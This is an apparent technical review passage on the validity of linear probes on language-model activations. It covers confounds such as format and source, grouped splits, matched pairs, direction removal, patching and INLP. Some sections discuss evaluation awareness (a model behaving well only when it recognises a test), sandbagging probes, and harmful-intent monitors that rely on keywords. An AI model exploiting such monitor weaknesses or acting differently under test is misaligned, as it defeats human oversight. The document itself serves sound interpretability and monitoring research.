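Sahoo and colleagues also ran two tests without probes. In the first, they assigned each written answer to the reasoning mode whose description it most resembled. The assigned mode matched the benchmark's mode 42.5% of the time. In the second, they pushed the activations from one mode's average towards another's while the model worked on tasks it had previously got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of these tasks, compared with 31.7% for pushes of the same size in random directions. If 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, $p = (5+1)/(20+1) \approx 0.286$. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe detected the format of the tasks and that no reasoning-specific geometry remains.

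### When the feature is the label

The fall to 33.5% is the study's main result, but the regression would have produced it whatever Qwen represents. An ordinary regression that includes an indicator for each source leaves residuals that average zero within each source. Because each source is also a class, the residuals average zero within each class. For any loss that is convex in the probe's output, as cross-entropy is, Jensen's inequality then gives

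$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(Wr+b,\,y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathcal{L}(W\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid y]+b,\,y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathcal{L}(b,\,y)\big]$$

In words, replacing every example by the average of its class can only lower the expected loss, and once those averages are all zero, the probe sees nothing but its own constant $b$. The best linear probe ignores the activations and guesses. *LEACE* (2023) proves this and the converse: linear probes are reduced to guessing exactly when all the class averages are equal. It uses the theorem to erase a concept from a network's activations on purpose. Regressing out the source did much the same to the reasoning label. (Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients a little, so traces of the averages can remain.)

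Suppose Qwen had a perfect deduction neuron at layer 32, which outputs 1 on every LogiQA task and 0 on all others. The regression would predict its output exactly from the source, leaving a residual of zero. If Qwen had no such neuron, the residuals would also contain no sign of one. A probe scores about a third in both cases, so we can't use its score to determine whether the neuron exists.

Research on brain scans has a useful check for this. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, which had to correct for sex and recruitment site, tested whether the scans predicted drinking, whether they predicted each confound, and whether each confound predicted drinking. In the reasoning data, the source predicts the label with 100% accuracy, so removing information about the source must also remove information about the label. The fact that the residuals no longer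 predict the source is therefore not enough to show that the correction worked.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source in the regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave a regression on only option count and response length to future work. That version probably wouldn't settle the question. Option count separates αNLI from the other two benchmarks but is the same for LogiQA and ARC, so regressing it out doesn't remove the difference between those two. In the four-option test, a probe already told them apart almost perfectly. The new probe would very likely score far above chance, but the score wouldn't show whether it was detecting a mode of reasoning or the difference between logic puzzles and school science.

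One of the reported baselines also looks wrong. Sahoo and colleagues give 33.3% as the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the number of options, and take it as confirmation that the number is easy to exploit. For three equally common classes, 33.3% is chance, which would suggest the opposite. The best such classifier answers "abductive" for every task with two options and "deductive" for every task with four:

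$$\frac{250 + 250}{750} \approx 66.7\%$$

Logistic regression can represent that rule, so the reported figure probably comes from an error in the code or data, such as recording the same option count for every task. The corrected figure would strengthen the case for a format leak.

The other two tests are weaker than they appear. If all 750 answers were scored, 42.5% is about 319 matches, where chance predicts 250, a difference of more than five standard deviations. By the study's own criterion, agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its reasoning to the task, though the agreement could also come from the subject matter of the answers. The steering test used at most 15 tasks, too few to detect a moderate effect. With 15 tasks, 40.0% is six solved and 31.7% is between four and five.

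The study's design therefore proves that a perfect probe is no evidence about reasoning when each label comes from its own dataset, because label and dataset are confounded. It remains unproven that Qwen lacks distinct reasoning modes.

Residuals can also still contain a leak that a linear probe cannot detect. Suppose that in one class a coordinate is always $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, and in another $+3$ or $-3$. Both averages are zero, yet squaring the coordinate separates the classes perfectly. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) shows that a polynomial probe of degree $N$ can do no better than guessing if the classes agree in all their moments up to order $N$ (their averages, then their variances and covariances, and so on).

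### Crossing the label with the feature

No regression can separate two things that never vary independently. The alternative is to find or write examples in which they do, so that the feature has the same distribution in every class:

$$P(s \mid y) = P(s)$$

Resampling is enough when the existing data contains every combination of label and shallow feature. Suppose 300 of 400 harmful prompts are long and 300 of 400 harmless ones are short. A classifier that uses only length gets 75% right. Keeping 100 prompts of each of the four kinds reduces its accuracy to 50% but discards half the data. Repeating examples from the rarer combinations avoids that loss but adds no new information. The brain-scan study tried both methods alongside regression. Neither could help with the reasoning data, which has no deductive task with two options and no abductive task with four.

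In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built the missing combinations for a different label, whether a prompt is a test or ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two apart, and it worries safety researchers because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. The usual evidence is a probe that separates benchmark questions from users' chats. Unlike chats, benchmark questions have a rigid layout, often with lettered options, so the probe may be detecting the layout.

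Devbunova compiled data for all four combinations of the two properties. Existing questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K served as tests with the layout, and opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot, served as ordinary use without it. She used the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations, as tests without the layout. She had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to represent ordinary use with the layout. She also sampled the ShareGPT messages to match the lengths of the benchmark questions. The median length was 248 characters for the questions and 113 for the raw messages.

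She then trained logistic regression on the last token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. Standard training used only the two natural cells, and paired training used all four. The percentages are for layer 24.

| Prompts | Context | Layout | Standard probe answers "evaluation" | Paired probe answers "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
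| MuTual, first lines | Evaluation | Free | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT | Deployment | Free | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT, rewritten | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe follows the layout in every row. It flags 94.5% of the users' requests rewritten to look like exam questions, and none of the test dialogues. A more formal tone without the layout has almost no effect. Small traces of the rewriting can also matter a lot. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer when rewriting a prompt, and the probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions before Devbunova removed those answers.

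This is good evidence about the standard probe, because its training data didn't separate context from layout and the new cells show which one it followed. Later studies still use that kind of contrast. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tests its probes on prompts from the benchmark MASK and from WildChat, a set of user conversations. As a control, it shows that random directions in the activations score close to 0.5. This rules out the possibility that any direction scores well, but a probe that had learned the layout would pass the same control.

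### What the paired probe learned

Devbunova takes the drop from 94.5% to 7.2% as a sign that the probe learns context once layout no longer predicts the label. But the comparison is uneven, because the standard probe had never seen a rewritten ShareGPT prompt, while the paired probe had trained on many of them and was tested on others from the same batch.

The design leaves another leak, because both deployment cells come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation cell does, so the source still determines the label. A probe could classify every row correctly from the topics ShareGPT users tend to ask about, since rewriting a request keeps its topic. If the random split can separate a message from its rewritten version, the probe may even be tested on a request whose other version was in its training data. Among the prompts with a benchmark layout, the probe could instead rely on DeepSeek-V3's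 style, because only the deployment prompts went through the rewriter.

The MuTual row is the most suspicious. The first line of an everyday dialogue gives little sign of a test, and Devbunova calls this cell an approximation. A probe that labels 100% of such lines "evaluation" has more likely learned what MuTual looks like. She also ran both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe labelled any of them "evaluation". A probe for context might miss some of these prompts because they imitate requests from malicious users, but missing all of them suggests that paired training taught the probe about its four training cells rather than about being tested.

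Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused Devbunova's prompts and asked 32 models directly whether each prompt was a test. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts, because its answers followed the layout, as the standard probe's did. This removes one reason to believe the paired probe but doesn't refute it, since a model may represent something that its answers don't express.

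They also trained probes on separate pairs of evaluation and deployment prompts and tested them on Devbunova's set. On ten Gemma models, the best layer in each model scored 0.63 to 0.75. These maxima are inflated, because each is the highest of 25 or more layers and appears to have been picked using the test scores. Averaged over layers, the probes scored between 0.46 and 0.60. Some information about context may carry over from one dataset to another, but far less than the paired probe's near-perfect scores suggest.

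A small analysis in the same study supports the suspicion about style. In Gemma-3-1B, one sparse-autoencoder feature had an average activation of 12.3 on the original benchmark questions, 1.7 on the ShareGPT requests rewritten into the same layout, and 0.04 on the MuTual lines. The feature distinguishes real benchmark questions from imitations and does not respond to evaluation in general. A paired probe could combine a cue like this with another for MuTual. Nayan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they used a different model than Devbunova did.

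They nevertheless conclude that models contain a signal for evaluation that doesn't depend on format. Their main evidence comes from questions about whether the model is under its developer's oversight. A probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, trained on the original questions, scored an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out ones and at least 0.983 on rewritten ones, while the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. But these rewrites put the same text before or after every question. If that text shifts all the activations by roughly the same vector $\delta$, then

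$$w^\top(h+\delta) = w^\top h + w^\top\delta$$

so every score moves by the same amount and the ranking stays as it was. Whatever separated the two classes before the rewriting, including differences in format, still separates them afterwards. The result shows that the probe is robust to added text, which is useful to know, but a test of format would have to change the format of one class and not the other.

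Fixing the crossed design would take several sources for each context, with some of them kept out of training.

### Splitting by word, template and source

A random split puts similar examples in both the training and test sets, so a probe can use in testing the same shallow feature it learned in training. A grouped split puts all the examples that share a feature in either the training set or the test set. This requires no new examples, only a record of each example's group.

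| Kept together | What no longer helps on test data |
|---|---|
| All prompts with the same key word | Memorised words |
| All prompts from the same template | Memorised phrasing |
| All prompts from the same source | Recognising the dataset |
| All versions of the same prompt | Recognising its content |
| Neighbouring positions in a text | Near-identical activations |

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* splits its invented stories about blame and responsibility by template. The stories belong to eight types of scenario, such as a company or a laboratory. The paper trains on seven types and tests on the eighth, and repeats this until each type has been left out once. It splits its real cases at random, so repeated content is more likely to affect those results.

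Some findings hold up when the test data is separated more strictly from the training data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* first tested its probes on random positions from the same sequence as the training positions. Its processes change slowly, so most test positions had a close neighbour in the training set. The study then repeated the test on a separate stretch of each sequence and on new sequences. The median $R^2$ over 240 combinations of model and process fell from 0.986 to 0.970 on the separate stretches and 0.976 on the new sequences. For one model and one setting of a slow process, $R^2$ fell further, from 0.88 to 0.64 and 0.74 respectively. The study suggests that a short stretch of such a process may not visit enough different states to train a probe, in which case part of the drop would come from a shortage of training data rather than from removing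 a leak.

Results for probes that detect harmful prompts vary much more. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.998 with ordinary test data and 0.918 for its best probe when it held out whole datasets. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.01 across random splits and 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, so the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of probe. An average over held-out datasets is therefore hard to interpret without the individual scores.

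The AUROC also depends on whether it is computed within each held-out dataset and then averaged, or computed once on the pooled predictions. In *Latent Undertow*, a small neural network had an average AUROC of 0.844 but a pooled AUROC of 0.747. It ranked prompts fairly well within each dataset, but its scores weren't on the same scale across datasets. The pooled AUROC is more relevant for a monitor with a single threshold. It is also the only option when a held-out dataset contains just one class, because AUROC requires examples of both.

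A score can drop under a grouped split for more than one reason. Fomin found that leaving out a dataset still lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points when he restricted the comparison to five datasets that each contain both harmful and harmless prompts. Knowing which of these datasets a prompt came from tells you much less about whether it is harmful, so something else must cause part of the drop.

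The split also leaves the shallow feature in the training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) makes this point about probes that grade the proficiency of language learners. Exams set different essay topics at different levels, so a probe can learn to predict the level from the topic. Holding out one collection of essays at a time lowers such a probe's score, but the probe still learns the topics because they predict the level in the collections it trains on. A poor score therefore doesn't mean that the activations lack information about proficiency, since a probe trained on better data might find it. The split also can't detect a shallow feature that all the groups share. If attacks are longer than ordinary prompts in every dataset, a probe that relies only on length can still score well.

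Finally, each label has to occur in more than one group. Holding out αNLI from the reasoning data, for example, would leave no examples of abduction to train on.

### Deleting the keywords

When the suspected feature is a set of words, a researcher can delete them from the test prompts and see how the probe's score changes. *The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) did this with probes for malicious intent on several language models, and their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

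It is tempting to read a fall of that size as the disappearance of the signal, but a probe with no information about the label scores 0.5. An AUROC of 0.10 means that the probe ranks the malicious prompt below the harmless one in 90% of pairs. Reversing the sign of its output gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(-s) = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}(s) > 0.90$$

So the probe's output still separates the two classes very well after the deletion, in the wrong order.

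The deletion itself could have caused the reversal. If the keyword list covers the words typical of malicious prompts but misses milder ones in harmless prompts, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process, a probe that responds to alarming words would rank the harmless prompts as more malicious. The deletion may also leave the malicious prompts short and broken in a way that the probe scores as very safe. Either explanation would support the study's conclusion that its probes depend heavily on keywords. But the activations could still contain other information about intent that the probe did not learn to use, because the keywords were enough during training.

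To test what the activations contain, the researcher has to delete the words from the training prompts as well and fit a new probe. She should also run a text-only baseline on the shortened prompts, since deleting more words from one class than from the other creates a new shallow feature.

The evidence to remove can be longer than a single word. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examined probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. Often the system prompt or the model's written reasoning already revealed the behaviour, and filtering out that text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The text has to be removed before the model reads it. If the filter only excludes the vectors at the revealing tokens from the probe's input, attention may already have copied their content to later positions.

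Disguising words, unlike deleting them, tests whether the network can recover them. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of up to 98.85% for probes transferred to models that had been fine-tuned to use ciphers, which replace the characters of a text. A word counter trained on plain text would fail on enciphered text, so the network must have decoded at least some of the content. But once a model has decoded a dangerous word, a probe can respond to that word just as it would in plain text.

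### Pairs with the same words and different labels

A matched pair consists of two texts that share the suspected feature and have opposite labels. The strictest version uses exactly the same words in a different order. "Anna owes Ben money" and "Ben owes Anna money" are such a pair if the label is whether Anna is in debt. Their averaged embeddings at layer 0 are identical,

$$\bar h_0(x^+) = \bar h_0(x^-)$$

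so any probe on that average, linear or not, gives both the same answer and gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy is 50% by construction. If a probe at a later layer does better, the network has used the order of the words.

By the theorem in *LEACE*, blocking only a linear probe just requires the two classes to have the same average embedding overall. The exclusive-or label met this condition by using every adjective equally often with and without "not". A text classifier can still predict that label by counting word pairs such as "not wonderful". Even exact pairs leave short sequences such as "Anna owes" as a clue, so the text-only baseline should include word pairs and triples.

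Exact pairs are hard to write for harmful requests, but near matches are possible. "How do I stop him from telling the police?" and "How do I tell the police to stop him?" share most of their words, and only the first suggests someone is covering up a crime. But if most of the harmful versions contain "from" and most of the harmless ones don't, that word again predicts the label, and a classifier trained on the pairs' word counts will detect it.

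These comparisons matter for monitors because much legitimate text uses the same words as harmful requests. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* describes probes that raise false alarms on harmless professional questions about biology because they react to sensitive terms. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness by rewriting harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their grammar.

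Both members of a pair have to be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a probe that relies on their shared words will predict the wrong label, and its accuracy can fall below 50%.

Matched pairs can be used for training as well as testing. *The Illusion of Intent* trains probes on pairs that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and reports a substantial improvement on such pairs in a preliminary pilot. Kale and Vishwanath also improved their prompt-injection probes by adding harmless look-alikes to the training data. In both cases the words no longer predict the label, so the probe must rely on other features to classify the examples correctly.

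Even after the shallow feature is removed, the probe may not find the feature the researcher had in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (2025) found that reducing safety classifiers' reliance on keywords was not enough, and that training also had to encourage the intended features. A probe that can no longer use words may rely on length, tone or the habits of whoever wrote the pairs, as Devbunova's paired probe may have relied on the source once the layout stopped helping. The researcher therefore has to rerun the text-only and layer-0 baselines on the new data after each redesign.

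## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe can outperform baselines built on the text, layer 0 and an untrained copy of the network, on data with no known leak, and still read information that the network doesn't use. This is possible because none of those comparisons involves the network's output. Leung calls even the rising curve for negated sentiment "a readout, not a localisation" and proposes an intervention as the next experiment.

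A probe can predict a network's output from a vector that has little effect on that output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models complete rhyming couplets after openings such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe on the line break predicted the last word of the second line much better than probes on the next few tokens did. To test whether this reflected planning, Ma and Rui replaced the vector at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost always kept the old one, because they take the rhyme from the word "fright" itself.

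### Changing the input

The simplest intervention tests the probe and leaves the network alone.

1. Change an input so that the property changes and as little else as possible does.
2. Run both versions through the network and apply the same probe, without retraining it.
3. Check that the probe's prediction moves to the new value.
4. Make a change that leaves the property as it was, and check that the prediction stays put.

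If a probe detects whether Anna is in debt, swapping the names in "Anna owes Ben money" should flip its prediction, but replacing "money" with "cash" should not.

A probe that relies on a shallow feature passes this test whenever the change also alters that feature. For instance, replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" flips Leung's plain-sentiment probe at layer 0. The words must therefore stay the same while the property changes. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) does this by asking whether A causes B and then whether B causes A. Even a probe that follows such changes perfectly may be reading something that has no effect on the network's output.

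### Removing a direction

To test for an effect, the researcher can delete what the probe reads while the network is running. She scales the probe's weights to length one, $\hat w = w/\lVert w\rVert$, and replaces each activation vector at the chosen layer by

$$h' = h - (\hat w^\top h)\,\hat w$$

Now $\hat w^\top h' = 0$, so the old probe outputs $\sigma(b)$ for every input. She runs the remaining layers on $h'$ and compares the network's output with the original.

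If a direction is removed at only one layer, later layers can write it back. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) prevents this by removing the direction at three points in every block.

Deleting almost any part of a layer's activations can disturb a network, because later layers were trained on complete activations. A drop in performance is evidence of use only if it is larger than the drop from removing a random direction at the same layer. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that removing the direction for one type of moral concern harmed text about that concern more than text about the others. But the study had no random-direction control, and it says that a generic effect of intervening could explain the result.

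The random direction should also remove about as much variance as the probe's direction. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, deleting a unit direction $v$ removes variance $v^\top \Sigma v$. With 4,096 coordinates, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of the total variance, and a probe's direction may carry far more. *Refit the Probe* therefore drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to the probe's, usually within 20%. Removing these reduced its models' above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4%.

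A weak random control can make an effect look more specific than it is. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features that align with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's true-or-false answer flipped. Removing features flipped 13% of answers when the features aligned with the probe and the output was sensitive to them, 6% when they only aligned with the probe, and 1% when they were chosen at random. But most features are inactive on any one input, so removing 16 random ones probably removed almost nothing.

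The gap between 13% and 6% also arises partly because Tiwari and colleagues chose the first set of features for its effect on the output. When they chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. The evidence better supports their more modest conclusion that a probe's weights alone don't show which parts of its direction matter to the network.

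### Copying activations between inputs

Activation patching tests whether a particular vector carries the information that decides the output.

1. Choose two inputs that lead to different answers, and call one clean and the other corrupted.
2. Run the clean input and store its activations.
3. Run the corrupted input, but at one layer and position, put in the stored vector.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the clean answer.
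5. Repeat for other layers, positions and components.

If $\ell$ is the score (logit) that the network gives to the clean answer, the recovery is

$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means the copied vector made no difference, and 1 means it restored the clean answer completely. Copying the last layer's vector at the position that produces the answer always gives 1, because the network computes the answer from that vector alone.

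Ma and Rui measured how often the second line took on the copied rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the rhyme word's vector worked in the early layers and stopped working at about layer 30. From there on, copying the vector at the line break worked instead, peaking at 63% at layer 33. That estimate is rough, with an interval of 48% to 78%, because it comes from five pairs of prompts.

They then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break. Each attention layer contains several heads, which move information independently. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and neither did patching the two or three heads that attend most strongly from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching the top five together produced the copied rhyme 46% of the time, an effect that testing heads one at a time would have missed.

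### A network that matches brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied all three interventions to networks small enough to check thoroughly. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to continue sequences such as "([{}])", in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. The basic task had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks closed 98% to 100% of brackets correctly when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

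Sharma and colleagues probed for the top bracket, depth and distance. The top bracket is the most recent one still open, and it determines which closing bracket is allowed. Depth is the number of open brackets. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting. A linear probe identified the top bracket with 1.000 accuracy. The depth probe was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, and the distance probe reached only 0.35.

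| Property | Intervention | Change in accuracy | Same intervention at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top bracket | Block the second layer's attention to the matching bracket | −0.967 | −0.014 |
| Depth | Remove the probe's direction | 0 | – |
| Distance | Remove 2 directions | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| Distance | Remove 8 directions | −0.015 | −0.485 |

The figures for the top bracket and depth come from harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types and depths up to 18. For the distance probe, random removals did far more damage than removing what the probe reads, so the near-zero results there don't come from an intervention too small to have an effect.

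Sharma and colleagues replaced an opening bracket in the input with one of another type. The top-bracket probe then gave the new type every time. The depth probe's readings stayed the same, as they should, because depth doesn't depend on bracket type. Testing the depth probe would require a change that alters the depth.

Patching showed that the network retrieves the top bracket in the second layer's attention. Copying in the clean vector at the closing position had no effect before that step and restored the right answer every time after it. Sharma and colleagues point out that the architecture guarantees the success after that step, since no later step draws on other positions. The lack of effect before it is informative, because it shows that the vector at the closing position did not yet hold anything that could correct the answer.

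Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network uses the top bracket, while depth and distance are decodable but not causally necessary. The evidence for the top bracket is strong, but the evidence against the other two is weaker because the probes read the output of the last block. If the removal was also done there, as the description suggests, it came after attention had already selected a bracket. They also removed the probes' directions from the vectors that attention compares to make that selection, and attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They report no random comparison for this test, but they accept that attention probably uses the information.

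Their results also include a check on the removal method. Accuracy fell far less when they removed the top bracket's own direction from the activations than when they blocked the attention link. The network certainly depends on the top bracket, so a small effect from removing a direction can't show that a network ignores a property.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar reason for caution in a version of the experiment with English sentences, where the network had to match a verb to its subject. Blocking the attention from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four trained copies. The fourth had learned to pass some of the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked the attention in both layers.

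### What one removed direction leaves behind

*Refit the Probe* shows why removing a probe's direction can have little effect. The study trained transformers and four other types of network on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a series of reorderings of three objects, and bracket depth. At each layer examined, it fitted a probe for the tracked quantity, removed the probe's direction, and fitted a new probe to the altered activations.

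In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On bracket depth, accuracy after the transformer's first block was 1.000 both before and after the removal. On odd and even strings, accuracy in the last block of Mamba (an architecture without attention) went from 0.987 to 0.988.

*Refit the Probe* explains this with two coordinates. Suppose the activations hold the label twice, and the probe happens to use the first copy:

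$$h = (y,\,y), \qquad \hat w = (1,\,0), \qquad h' = (0,\,y)$$

The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the second coordinate. If the later layers also use the second coordinate, the output doesn't change, even though the network depends entirely on $y$. If they use the first, performance collapses even though the second coordinate still contains the label. So the network may use the property even when the deletion has no effect, and a large drop shows only that the network relied on the copy the researcher deleted.

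Fitting a new probe after the removal takes very little compute and shows whether the information can still be decoded. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) argues against training the checking probe on altered activations, because the network is frozen and can't relearn what the intervention removed. This objection is fair for copies of the information that no later layer uses. But researchers usually don't know which copies those are, so if a new probe succeeds, they can't interpret a null result from the intervention.

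### Amnesic probing

The earlier paper *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) also deleted everything that a linear probe could read about a property. It used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a linear classifier for the property, removes the classifier's directions, and repeats this on what is left until a new classifier does no better than always giving the most common label. The paper applied INLP to BERT's last layer and measured how well BERT could still predict words.

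Removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Removing information about where phrases begin barely changed word prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%, although a probe could detect those positions with 85% accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy didn't predict how much removing a property lowered word prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case removing them at the last layer can't show whether BERT uses them.

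INLP often deletes far more than the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared INLP with mean projection, which uses the class averages to calculate one direction per class and removes those directions. Word prediction accuracy again started at 94.1%.

| Property removed | INLP, directions | Accuracy after (%) | Random (%) | Mean projection, directions | Accuracy after (%) | Random (%) |
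|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine part of speech | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

For the first two properties, INLP removed nearly all 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors, and random removal did even more damage. With mean projection, random removal did almost no damage, and the effect of each property was clear.

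Mean projection needs so few directions because of the theorem in *LEACE*, by which linear probes can only guess once all the class averages are equal. For two classes with averages $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, let $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ and $\hat\delta = \delta/\lVert\delta\rVert$. After removing $\hat\delta$, the difference between the averages is

$$\delta - (\hat\delta^\top\delta)\,\hat\delta = 0$$

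In the example with two copies, $\delta$ points along $(1,1)$, so removing it erases both copies. Removing one direction can therefore be enough to erase a two-way label, but the direction a probe learns is usually the wrong one to remove.

*Refit the Probe* used INLP to remove up to 100 of 128 directions. It reports that removing a single direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of above-chance accuracy on odd and even strings and on reorderings, but an appendix gives 19% and 32% for two of the networks, which is hard to reconcile with that maximum. Removing all the directions INLP found eliminated 78% to 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 4% for the same number of random directions.

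Those large drops are less surprising than they look, because each label was also the answer the network had been trained to give, and most of the removals took place after the last block, where little more than the output layer remains. An output layer works much like a linear probe, so it can hardly succeed when every linear probe fails. Bracket depth in the transformer gives better evidence, because the removal came after the first of four blocks. Deleting 32 directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random directions.

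A null result from one Mamba network on odd and even strings is more informative. Removing 23 directions left a new probe with 51.4% accuracy, close to guessing, but the network still performed as well as before. The network evidently didn't need the answer in a linearly readable form at that point in the network, though the answer could have survived in a nonlinear form.

### When the removed direction carries the leak

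Removing a direction can also remove a shallow feature correlated with the property, and the effect on the output may come from that feature alone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the property's own coordinates are enough for perfect accuracy, because using both can widen the margin between the classes.

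Suppose one coordinate, $z_p$, holds whether a request is harmful, another, $z_s$, holds whether it contains alarming words, and the probe's direction is $\hat w = (0.8,\,0.6)$. Removing it changes the second coordinate to

$$z_s' = z_s - 0.6\,(0.8\,z_p + 0.6\,z_s) = 0.64\,z_s - 0.48\,z_p$$

A network that refuses requests only because of alarming words doesn't use $z_p$, but its refusals will still change, because the removal has shrunk $z_s$ and mixed $z_p$ into it. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses harmfulness. Removing a random direction doesn't expose the error, since that direction is unlikely to carry much of either feature.

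To check whether removing a property had also damaged other information, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the network as an extra input, retrained its output layer, and measured whether performance recovered. In the rerun by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, accuracy after mean projection recovered to about 97% for all three properties, while after INLP it recovered to only 87% for grammatical relations. This control can detect the loss of unrelated information, but it fails when the input words leak the label. If alarming words predict the label, for example, giving back the label also restores most of the network's information about those words.

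Researchers can answer the objection by holding the shallow feature fixed while the property changes. They first fit the direction on data in which the feature is equally common in both classes, so that it no longer makes the class averages differ. They then remove that direction and measure the effect on matched pairs. For comparison, they also remove the shallow feature's own direction. If that changes the output just as much, the leak remains a possible explanation.

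Patching between the members of a matched pair is a more direct test. "Anna owes Ben money" and "Ben owes Anna money" contain the same words, so copying a vector from the first to the second can't change which words are present. If the copied vector changes the network's answer to "Who is in debt?" from Ben to Anna, the network is using something about who owes whom. It could still be using the rule that the first name is the debtor, so the pairs should include sentences such as "Anna is owed money by Ben", where that rule gives the wrong answer.

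*Refit the Probe* built a stricter set of this kind for networks trained to name the top bracket. A classifier on bracket counts scored 75% on the original data. In the new set, sequences with different answers had the same bracket counts and the same last four tokens, so that classifier scored exactly 50%. A probe on the transformer's third block still scored 96%. Copying activations between such sequences would test whether the network uses the top bracket, because neither the counts nor the last four tokens could explain a change in its answer.
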